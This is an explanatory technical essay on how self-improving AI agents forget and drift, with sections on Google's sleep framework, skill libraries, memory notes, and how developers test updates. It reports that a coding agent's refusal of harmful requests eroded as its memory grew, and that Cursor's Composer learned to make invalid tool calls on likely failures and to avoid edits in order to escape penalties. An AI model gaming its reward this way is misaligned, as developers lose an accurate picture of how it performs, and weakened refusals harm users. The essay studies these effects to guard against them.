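L_B + (λ/2) × [F_1(w_1 − w_1*)² + F_2(w_2 − w_2*)² + …]

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the network learned the old skill, F_i is an estimate of how much that skill depends on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Both methods require a record of what to protect, so neither directly protects a rare task if nobody stored examples of it.

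### Google's sleep framework

A third approach is to put new learning into new weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026) presents the framework by Behrouz and colleagues as a way for deployed models to keep learning. Its first stage, consolidation, uses new weights to move recent learning into more stable parts of the network. The second, dreaming, trains the model on text it wrote itself.

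The network contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A fast block learns new material quickly but soon overwrites it. Before that happens, the system calculates the fast block's next update without applying it and adds a small set of weights to the slower block after it. It trains only these added weights, so that the model with the update behaves like the model without it. It then applies the update and clears any temporary weights that earlier rounds added to the fast block.

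The old version of the model acts as the teacher. The new version generates text, and training moves its probabilities for each word toward the teacher's. The new version also continues passages that the teacher wrote, and earns a reward for matching their meaning and wording. Because the new version is trained to match the teacher, consolidation will preserve the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge.

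Freezing the older weights prevents training from overwriting them, but performance on old tasks may still change because the network may also use the added weights on those tasks. Consolidation is also difficult to undo. Switching off the added weights would not restore the earlier model, because the fast block has since changed.

Behrouz and colleagues tested forgetting with consolidation alone, without dreaming. In one test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, including 77 kinds of banking question and 150 kinds of request to an assistant. Models trained with the consolidation method were the most accurate on all three datasets, ahead of those trained with elastic weight consolidation.

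In another test, a model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. When the lessons were only in its prompt, it lost most of its gains. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning was worse than the prompt alone on at least one language.

This is good evidence that consolidation can help a model retain one lesson when it learns the next. It doesn't show that a model can practice offline repeatedly without forgetting, which matters more for self-practice. Behrouz and colleagues themselves identify repeated self-improvement as a possible cause of forgetting.

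### How the model learns to dream

Dreaming starts with some context, such as a passage about a historical event, and a test of what the model should be able to do afterwards. The model writes several candidate training texts based on the context. As it writes, it activates an extra, randomly chosen group of weights in each block to bring in knowledge it wouldn't normally connect with the subject.

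A program scores each text by the gradient of the model's training loss on it. A high score presumably means the text would change the model a lot, either because it contains something new or is wrong. The program keeps the texts with the highest scores, plus some random ones for variety.

The system then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each remaining text, using a LoRA adapter. A text receives a reward of 1 if its copy does better on the test than the original model, and 0 otherwise. Further training makes the model more likely to write texts like those that received a 1.

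Most of this method comes from SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). SEAL also has a model write its own training material, fine-tunes the model on each candidate and rewards the candidates that raise a test score. Behrouz and colleagues add the gradient score to consider more candidates without fine-tuning on all of them. They also add the random weights to produce less predictable texts and put consolidation first to reduce forgetting.

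The table shows how often models could answer questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, without having the passages in front of them.

| Training | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep framework with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep framework without the gradient score | 47.1% | 45.2% |
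| Sleep framework without random weights | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from self-written training material, which SEAL already used. On 200 passages, the sleep framework beats SEAL by three percentage points, or about 29 of 974 questions. The model learned those passages in a single run, so the test shows little about what would happen over 200 nights.

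The few-shot test used puzzles from ARC, in which a model sees a few examples of a pattern in colored grids and must apply it to a new grid. A model with 1 billion parameters succeeded 80% of the time with the sleep framework and 72.5% with SEAL. Without any training on the puzzles, it never succeeded. However, Behrouz and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, chosen from those that models can solve under standard conditions. With five dreams per puzzle, the scores correspond to 32 and 29 successes out of 40, too small a difference to show that the sleep framework is better.

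Both methods depend heavily on the test that determines the reward. Suppose 90% of a user's requests are about calendars and 10% about spreadsheets, but the test contains only spreadsheets. A dream that raises success on spreadsheets from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers success on calendars from 0.80 to 0.75 earns the full reward. The change in success in use is

0.1 × 0.10 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.035

The model would learn to write more dreams like this one, even though they make it less useful. Drawing the test from the user's own requests, as Sleep-Time Evolving does for its practice environments, would tie the reward to the deployment distribution p. The test would also have to be large, because the reward is all or nothing and one extra correct answer earns as much as ten. With only about five questions per SQuAD passage, a useless dream could earn the reward through one lucky guess.

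Research on people partly supports the comparison with sleep. Behrouz and colleagues liken consolidation to slow-wave sleep, when the brain strengthens recent memories, and dreaming to REM sleep. In 2018, Schapiro and colleagues scanned people's brains while they rested after studying 15 objects. Activity in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, suggested that it more often replayed the objects people remembered less well, and more replay predicted better memory later. This resembles practicing weak skills first, but the people were awake and replaying things they had really seen, while a model's dreams are new text that may be false. The experiment also doesn't show whether the brain prioritizes what a person will need, which is the harder problem for a practicing agent.

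### Skill libraries

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SpeedRunner, which improves an agent by editing its library of programs. After every ten task attempts, a coding agent searches the records for failures and adds, edits or deletes skills. In one case, a skill for traveling to a resource kept returning "not found", so the coding agent wrote another that searches the surrounding area. The environment supplies the tasks, so SpeedRunner tests how to store experience more than how to choose what to practice.

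On BabyAI, a simulated grid world where the agent follows instructions, the agent's success rate rose from about 67% to nearly 100%. It also used about an eighth as many output tokens, because it could call a finished program instead of working out each move. In Crafter, a survival game, SpeedRunner did better than the alternatives but still completed less than 30% of the achievements.

SpeedRunner saves each old version of the library with the attempts that used it. The coding agent can check whether a skill got worse after an edit, and could restore that skill's earlier version. This is much more precise than restoring an old set of weights because it can leave the other skills unchanged.

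Skills in a library can depend on one another. In Crafter, about 15% of the possible calls from one skill to another existed, compared with 0.05% for Voyager, an older system. Shared code makes a library compact, but a faulty edit to a common helper can break every skill that calls it.

SpeedRunner doesn't rerun old tasks to check for lost skills, because Huang and colleagues assume that a real task can't be repeated. After learning a new task, its library scored 3.3 points lower on an earlier one. In the 30-episode tests used for the main results, a drop of that size would be one episode per run, so it is weak evidence of forgetting. Wang and colleagues' robot is better protected against larger losses because it tests each revision on all 22 practice tasks, but this requires a simulator that can rerun them.

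A skill library can also cause harm as it grows. The agent has to read the list of available skills before it chooses one, so SpeedRunner hides helper functions that only other skills need. In Crafter, three competing methods accumulated more material than the model could read at once, and their sleep phases then stopped producing changes.

### Notes and Anthropic's dreaming

Notes are the easiest of the three to correct, if someone or something notices the mistake. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how Claude models write notes during work and revise them later by "dreaming". Unlike the dreaming in Google's framework, this leaves the model's weights unchanged.

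机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiments, gives an example from the game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east. It used a building called the Pokémon Center as a landmark but recorded it as being on the east side instead of the west, so it concluded that it had already crossed. It marked the mountain as finished, then fell down a one-way ledge that led back to an earlier road.

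Anthropic ran the dreaming process on the folder containing this false note. Claude compared the note with the record of the session, found the error and corrected it. It crossed the mountain and reached the next city with the corrected note, but fell back three times and never got there with the old one. This is only one example, but it shows why an agent should keep its original logs, since a summary of the notes alone would probably have repeated the mistake.

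Another experiment tested what Claude should write down. Claude answered a series of questions by searching a database, and saw the right answer after each one. It started each question in a new session with only its notes from earlier sessions. Notes raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838, according to a Korean summary of the work, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026).

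机器之心 reports that two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, lost most of the benefit of having notes when Anthropic told them to record only failures. One likely reason is that a list of failures leaves out the methods that worked. It also gives a distorted picture of the task, much as the agent that practiced only on the dates it had misread would learn to misread the others. An agent's notes should cover its successes as well, even though it may be right to spend most of its practice on weak skills.

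Keeping more notes does not always help an agent. After about 10,000 steps of the game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had written nine files and won four. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the notes explain only part of the difference. But Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date, and it spent more and more time managing them. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that added notes but never revised or deleted them scored 0.21 after some facts changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

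A false note does the most damage when an agent reads it at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits this risk by automatically loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to its other notes. A false line in the loaded part could still affect every task.

Anthropic provides several ways to undo a bad note. Each change creates a permanent version that developers can restore, according to its documentation, *Using agent memory*. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that Dreaming reads up to 100 past sessions and builds a new set of notes while leaving the original intact. Developers can let it update the notes automatically or review the changes first.

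### Training a model to rewrite notes

Anthropic's models select what to keep themselves. In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model to rewrite an agent's notes, using the agent's later success as the reward. The model reads a group of notes and the logs they came from, then replaces the notes with a smaller set. Anything it leaves out disappears from the active notes.

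Let U(S) be the agent's average score on a set of evaluation tasks when it uses the notes S. The reward for writing S is

U(S) + α × [U(S) − average U(S with some notes hidden)]

where α sets the weight of the second term. If the full set gives a score of 0.60 and hiding some notes at random lowers it to 0.50, the second term adds 0.10α. If the notes repeat one another, hiding a few makes little difference. If some are harmful, hiding them may raise the score, so the second term can become negative.

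On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the agent succeeded on 41.1% of tasks, seven percentage points more than the strongest alternative, and its notes took up a twelfth of the space. The method also performed best in two other environments without further training.

The evaluation tasks have the same influence here as the test in Google's framework. A note about restoring a deleted file may matter only once a year. If no evaluation task requires it, the model is not penalized for omitting it and learns to leave such notes out. In use, the system rewrites only new notes and old ones that the agent has recently looked up, which gives rarely used notes some protection. The original logs also remain, so a developer could recover the lost information.

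### Changes in behavior that nobody practiced

Self-improvement can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it accumulated a memory of its own work. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

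The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the memory alone caused the change. A plausible explanation is that a record of completed coding tasks contains many examples of doing what the user asked and few of refusing. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references helped but did not fully restore its original behavior.

Training the weights can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, including models trained with Absolute Zero, which practiced only on small programming problems. Even harmless practice material can do this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

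Models can also become less cautious about their own knowledge, like the models that almost stopped replying "I don't know" after training on answerable math problems. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which models learned math from versions of themselves that had extra information, such as a solution. The models improved quickly on familiar problems but expressed less uncertainty as they reasoned. Their performance dropped by up to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

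An average success rate can hide a drop in refusals of harmful requests. If 1% of requests are harmful and the refusal rate falls by 45 percentage points, average success falls by only 0.45 points. A modest improvement at common tasks would more than offset that, so developers need to test refusals separately after practice. They also need a way to undo harmful changes. For Shao and colleagues' coding agent, removing the accumulated memory should restore the original behavior. An agent that had trained its weights would have to return to a saved copy and lose everything else it had learned since.

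## Measuring and limiting the gap between practice and real use

A saved copy of the agent lets developers undo a night of practice, but only if they notice that the practice did harm. The practice score may not show this. For example, the laundry-folding robot's practice score doubled while its success in use fell. Developers get better evidence by comparing practice tasks with logged requests and by testing the agent on real tasks it has not practiced.

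### Measuring the gap

To compare the tasks, developers can train a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on equal numbers of practice tasks and logged requests. They then check how often it can tell which is which on examples it hasn't seen. If the classifier is right only half the time, it has found no difference. The best possible classifier would reach

accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

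The distance in the laundry example is 0.6, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. A real classifier may miss some differences, so an accuracy of *a* means that the distance is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error.

Some of the differences a classifier finds between practice tasks and real ones don't matter. Tasks written by a language model may have perfect spelling, while users typing in a hurry make mistakes. A classifier could separate the two by spelling alone, even if the work requested were the same. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the classifier only the type of task, the tools and the kinds of file involved.

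A simpler measure is *coverage*, the share of logged requests whose type the agent has practiced at least a certain number of times. It also produces a list of gaps, which is more useful for planning the next night's practice than a single distance. But coverage depends on how finely developers divide requests into types. For example, an agent can have full coverage of "spreadsheets" without having practiced making a pivot table.

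The most direct measure of the gap is the agent's success rate on recent real tasks kept out of practice. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran a similar test with benchmark tasks. They compared six methods of writing skills for an agent on six benchmarks. Five of the methods repeatedly revise the skill after practice. Because test tasks can be harder than training tasks, they measured each gain against the same agent without a skill. Of the 36 skills, 21 raised the score on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

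In one run, a skill contained a rule to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit changed the rule to always create one, which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. The training and test tasks were of the same kind, so a skill can lose part of its gain even when the mix of tasks changes little. Piao and colleagues also had a language model predict the effect of individual edits by reading them. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.39 on one benchmark and about zero on another, so reading an edit is a poor substitute for running it.

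### Why logs mislead

A log records what people asked this agent to do, which may differ from what they want done. Suppose people want help with email and spreadsheets equally often, and the agent succeeds at 90% of email tasks and 50% of spreadsheet tasks. Some users stop asking after a failure, so email requests fall by 2% each week and spreadsheet requests by 10%. After ten weeks, spreadsheets make up only 30% of the log. If the agent matched its practice to the log, it would practice spreadsheets less and give users even less reason to come back. The strength of this effect in real agents is unknown. New users' first requests should show less of it, because these users haven't yet learned what the agent does badly.

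Developers can bias a log when they clean it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions to its work. At first, the company discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts weren't penalized. The remaining data made the model look better than it was. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

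Success rates from logs can also overstate the benefit of practice, because they include successes that would have happened anyway. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, ran an agent on 240 cases with and without a stored skill. It succeeded in 227 cases with the skill, including 204 in which it also succeeded without it. The skill fixed 23 failures and caused seven new ones, for a net gain of 6.7 percentage points. A log of only the attempts with the skill would show a 94.6% success rate, but not how small the gain was. Running each task both with and without the skill measures the gain, but doubles the number of runs.

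Even an unbiased log goes out of date. Suppose a user makes 20 requests a day, and the share about travel rises steadily from 10% to 20% over 50 days. An estimate from all 1,000 requests has a standard error of about one point, but on average it will be 15%, five points below the current share. An estimate from the last 100 requests will be only half a point too low on average, but its standard error is four points.

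### Importance weights

If developers know p and q, they can correct a practice score for the difference. They give each practice episode an *importance weight*,

w = p/q

so that a task type that is seven times as common in use as in practice counts seven times as much. In the laundry example, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), so the weights are 7 for clearing a table, 1 for loading the dishwasher and 1/7 for folding. Of 1,000 episodes at the robot's final success rates, 80 would be successes at clearing tables, 130 at the dishwasher and 490 at folding. The weighted score is

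(7 × 80 + 1 × 130 + 490/7) / 1,000 = 0.76

which is the robot's success rate in use. The unweighted practice score was 0.70.

When tasks don't fall into neat types, the classifier can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of practice tasks and logged tasks, and it gives a task a probability c of coming from the log, the task's weight is c/(1 − c). A perfect classifier would give table-clearing a probability of 0.875, which makes its weight 7.

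The correction makes the estimate noisier. The 100 table-clearing episodes now carry 70% of the total weight, so a few lucky attempts at that task can change the result noticeably. The *effective sample size* is the number of episodes drawn from real use that would carry about as much information:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

= 1,000² / (100 × 49 + 200 × 1 + 700 × 1/49) ≈ 196

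This rule of thumb assumes that success is about equally variable on every type. By this measure, more than 800 of the 1,000 episodes add nothing to the estimate, and its standard error rises from 1.4 points to about 3.

Developers could also apply the weights during training, but each folding attempt would then count for only a seventh as much, which would cancel the extra practice on folding. The few table-clearing attempts, including the unlucky ones, would strongly influence the network. The weights are therefore better suited to measuring performance. EES, the rule from Kumar and colleagues, uses p to decide what to practice but does not weight what is learned from that practice.

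Weights can't make up for tasks missing from practice. If a tenth of requests were for ironing and the robot never practiced it, q would be zero and the weight undefined. The practice results would then narrow the success rate in use only to a ten-point range. Weights also pass on errors in the practice environment, and a simulator's mistakes on table-clearing would count seven times. Like SAMPLR's correction for hidden facts, weights require the true frequencies, which a biased log doesn't provide.

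### How far the benefits reach

How much a mismatch between practice and real use matters depends on how well practice on one task carries over to others. If it carried over to every task, developers would hardly need to worry about the mismatch.

Lin and colleagues had a model work on a document before the user asked about it, and measured how the benefit of this advance work varied with the predictability of the question. They split school math problems into a story, which the model saw in advance, and a question, which came later. They scored each question's predictability by its log-probability given the story under another language model, Llama2-70B, and sorted the questions into five groups by this score. On both versions of the test, advance work helped more when the questions were more predictable. However, the more predictable questions were also simpler, so predictability may not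 be the only reason.

Advance work let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computing after the question arrived. The savings depended on how many questions shared a story. With ten questions per story, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that computing costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. When the models had plenty of computing available after the question arrived, advance work slightly lowered accuracy on the school problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that notes irrelevant to the question may have distracted the models.

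Skills learned from earlier tasks also help most on tasks close to the originals. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested a service by the company Zep that turns successful attempts into written skills. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, first attempted each task, and an outside check verified the result. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at different levels of reasoning effort.

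| Benchmark | Group of tasks | Gain from skills, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | A skill cites the strong model's attempt at this task | 5.9 to 22.2 |
| AppWorld | Other tasks from the same scenarios | −1.4 to 2.1, with one exception of 9.0 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office tasks) | The strong model succeeded | 11.0 to 18.2 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | The strong model failed | 2.0 to 5.6 |
| τ³-bench (banking support) | The strong model succeeded in all four attempts | 17.0 on average |
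| τ³-bench | The strong model never succeeded | 0.6 on average |

The second row is the most surprising, because tasks in an AppWorld scenario differ only in details such as names and amounts. Even so, a skill for the scenario rarely helped on tasks whose own attempts it did not cite. The exception was GPT-6 Luna at its lowest reasoning effort. Without skills, it succeeded on 68.5% of AppWorld tasks, compared with at least 86.8% in every other setting, so it had the most room to improve.

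These groups were not random, and the models with skills also had a longer prompt and an extra tool, so the exact differences are uncertain. Chalef and colleagues found better transfer on ALFWorld, where the test rooms did not appear in the attempts that produced the skills. Success rose by 8.2 or 32.6 points, depending on which worked example was in the prompt. But ALFWorld has only six task types, so a new game may need nearly the same procedure as an old one.

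Practice can also fail to carry over when the tasks stay the same but the model or its settings change. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested playbooks, which are written procedures that a stronger model distills from an agent's past attempts. On customer-service tasks, they tried 135 combinations of playbook, receiving model and subject area. About seven of these should look significant by chance even if no playbook has any effect. After they corrected for this, only one combination had a clear effect, a gain of 9.7 points. Other combinations may also have had effects, because many of the estimates were imprecise. Across the 81 combinations within one family of models, playbooks helped an average of 1.7 points more in their own subject area than in others.

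Small changes in settings sometimes mattered more than the subject of the tasks. One playbook raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld by 6.9 points when the model always chose the most probable next word, but lowered it by 16.0 points when the choices were slightly random. Another playbook came from a research agent that could read 32,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time. When a different model used it with a limit of 128,000, that model's searches rose from 5.9 to 15.7 per question, partly because it repeated searches. Developers may change an agent's model or settings several times a year, so skills from earlier practice need retesting even if users' requests stay the same.

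### Mixing in real tasks

The simplest control is to draw part of the practice from the log. If a share ε of practice comes from real requests, the total variation distance is multiplied by 1 − ε, and no importance weight can exceed 1/ε. In the laundry example, drawing a fifth of practice from the log reduces the distance from 0.6 to 0.48 and raises the effective sample size from 196 to about 410. Drawing half reduces the distance to 0.3 and raises the sample size to about 690. Real tasks also help the agent retain skills it might otherwise forget, and they can guide the questions it writes for itself, as the human examples did in R-Few.

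Each real task used for practice leaves less time for the weak skills that idle practice was meant to improve. Real tasks also require a way to check success, permission to use someone's data, and often a copy of the original files or accounts. Once a task has been used for practice, it is no longer suitable for testing.

Cursor makes more direct use of real requests. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, so they train Composer further on live interactions. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from real conversations. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often with this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. One person's agent could never collect that much data, and Cursor's users encounter each new version's mistakes.

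Mixing in real tasks doesn't bring back requests that users have stopped making, and it doesn't correct a faulty success signal. Cursor's Composer model, for example, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of conversations with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. All of those conversations were real, so a comparison between practice tasks and logged requests would have shown no difference.

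### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can also penalize an update for changing the agent's behavior too much. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new policy and the old one:

D = average of log(new probability / old probability)

The average is over attempts by the new policy, and each probability is for all the actions in an attempt. Training then maximizes the reward minus αD, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Limiting D also limits the harm, because the success rate can change by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points.

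This guarantee holds only for the tasks on which developers measure D. Suppose D averages 0.02 over the laundry robot's practice. Clearing tables makes up a tenth of that practice, so D could be as high as 0.2 on that task if the robot's behavior on the others stayed the same. Success at clearing tables could then fall by up to 32 points. The guarantee sets no limit for a task that is missing from practice.

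The limit also resets with each update if developers compare the new policy with the previous night's, so three nights at 0.02 could lower practice success by 30 points. Comparing every update with the original policy would prevent this, but would also limit how much the agent could improve. A strong penalty slows improvement because it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. The penalty limits the damage from bad labels or a bad mix of tasks, but doesn't correct either.

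### Keeping the scorer and the policy on the same data

Many agents find out only at the end of an attempt whether they succeeded. A learned scorer can estimate which steps helped, but it may misjudge situations missing from its training data. Like a fixed world model, it becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this with Q-Evolve, a method described in *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization*. In each round, they train the scorer on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. They then improve the policy using the same attempts, so the scorer only has to score steps in its training data. The improved policy makes fresh attempts for the next round.

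The scorer estimates the future reward V from each situation. For a step that takes the agent from situation s to s′, with an immediate reward r, the surprise is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If finding the right drawer raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.7, δ is about 0.3. The step's final score also includes a share of the surprises that follow it. Training makes steps with positive scores more likely and steps with negative scores less likely, with a cap on how much each can change.

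Q-Evolve scored 89.6 on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.8 for the best earlier method. On WebShop, the two were almost equal, at 70.5 and 70.3. With a different 7-billion-parameter model, one round of Q-Evolve scored 87.3 in unfamiliar rooms after 13,000 environment steps, while the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods scored 77.6 after 320,000. Q-Evolve differs from these methods in several ways, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from sharing the data.

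The method requires expert demonstrations and a newly trained scorer in every round. It also learns only from actions the expert or the agent has already tried. "In-distribution" in the title means the scorer and the policy learn from the same data, which may still differ from what the agent encounters in deployment. If 70% of the attempts are at folding laundry, the scorer will be most reliable on laundry.

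### Testing an update before release

None of these controls guarantees that a night's practice helped, so developers can test each update on recent real tasks and release it only if it passes. Many updates will probably fail. In an experiment on the software and instructions around coding agents, *VERSE* (2026) found that few draft changes fixed the failures they targeted.

Keeping every update that raises a test score can work badly when an agent reuses a small test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that repeatedly revised their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score on the same 40 problems. In an experiment where no large improvement was possible, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a fresh set of problems, at least 72% of those changes did not help, and the most fragile model's score fell by 4.9 points.

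PACE instead treats each test as a series of bets. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores any on which they tie. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. The update passes if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better, its chance of passing is at most 5%, even though the test can stop at any time. In a separate experiment with one real improvement among many useless changes, PACE accepted only the improvement.

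PACE looks for evidence of an improvement. Developers may instead want to know whether an update causes a loss, which can take many more tasks. Suppose the current version succeeds on 80% of real tasks and the update on 78%. Developers want a 5% risk of blocking an update that is equally good and an 80% chance of catching this one. These requirements correspond to the numbers 1.645 and 0.842 from the normal distribution. If each version attempts a different set of tasks, each set needs

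(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.02² ≈ 5,100 tasks

It is much more efficient to run both versions on the same tasks, because only the tasks on which they differ matter. Suppose the update breaks 5% of tasks and fixes 3%, so the versions differ on 8%. The test then needs about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.08 / 0.02² ≈ 1,240 tasks

The update should break about 62 of these tasks and fix 37, a net loss of 25. Chance alone would rarely produce a net loss of 17 or more, so developers could block any update that reaches that number. But this rule releases a fifth of the updates that cause a two-point loss. A stricter rule allows a net loss of at most eight tasks:

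| Rule | Equally good updates blocked | Updates with a two-point loss released |
|---|---|---|
| Block at a net loss of 17 or more | 5% | 20% |
| Release only at a net loss of 8 or less | 20% | 5% |

The stricter rule seems better for practice that happens every night, because blocking a harmless update wastes one night, while the losses from harmful updates can accumulate once they are released. Piao and colleagues are even more cautious and keep a change only if it fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks.

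A person who makes 20 requests a day would need two months to supply 1,240 tasks, and by then the older ones might no longer be typical. Ten days would supply 200, enough to detect a loss of about five points. An agent that behaves more randomly needs a larger test, because its two versions will differ on more tasks by chance. If they differ on 20% of tasks, detecting a two-point loss takes about 3,100 tasks. Each task also needs a reliable check and a way to recreate its starting conditions. Recreating them may be impossible if, for example, the task was to book a flight that has since departed.

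The more updates developers test, the more likely it is that a harmful one will pass. If an agent produces 20 harmful updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. PACE has this limitation too, because its guarantee applies to each update separately. Reusing the same test tasks increases the risk, since the agent can gradually adapt to them. To limit this, developers can replace the oldest test tasks with new requests and move the old ones into practice.

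If a type of task makes up 1% of requests, a test of 1,240 tasks will contain only about 12 examples of it. Rare but important tasks therefore need their own tests, and so do refusals of harmful requests. Lin, Sun and Zhang also recommend checking costs and whether the agent stops when it should, because their research agent made far more searches without a clear gain in accuracy. Because the test comes from the log, it will also not include requests that users have given up making.

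### Rolling back

If a harmful update passes the test, developers need a way to return to an earlier version. Zep's service keeps every version of a skill, and restoring an old one creates a new version, so the history stays complete. Restoring a version does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or placing an order.

Developers also have to notice the harm. After release, the two versions usually handle different requests, so detecting a two-point loss again takes about 5,100 requests for each version. A user who makes 20 requests a day would need more than eight months to make that many with the new version alone. A company with 1,000 users making requests at that rate could collect them in about six hours, but only if all the users received the same update. When each agent practices on its own user's tasks, every update is different, and developers can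 learn little from other users' results about whether a particular update did harm.
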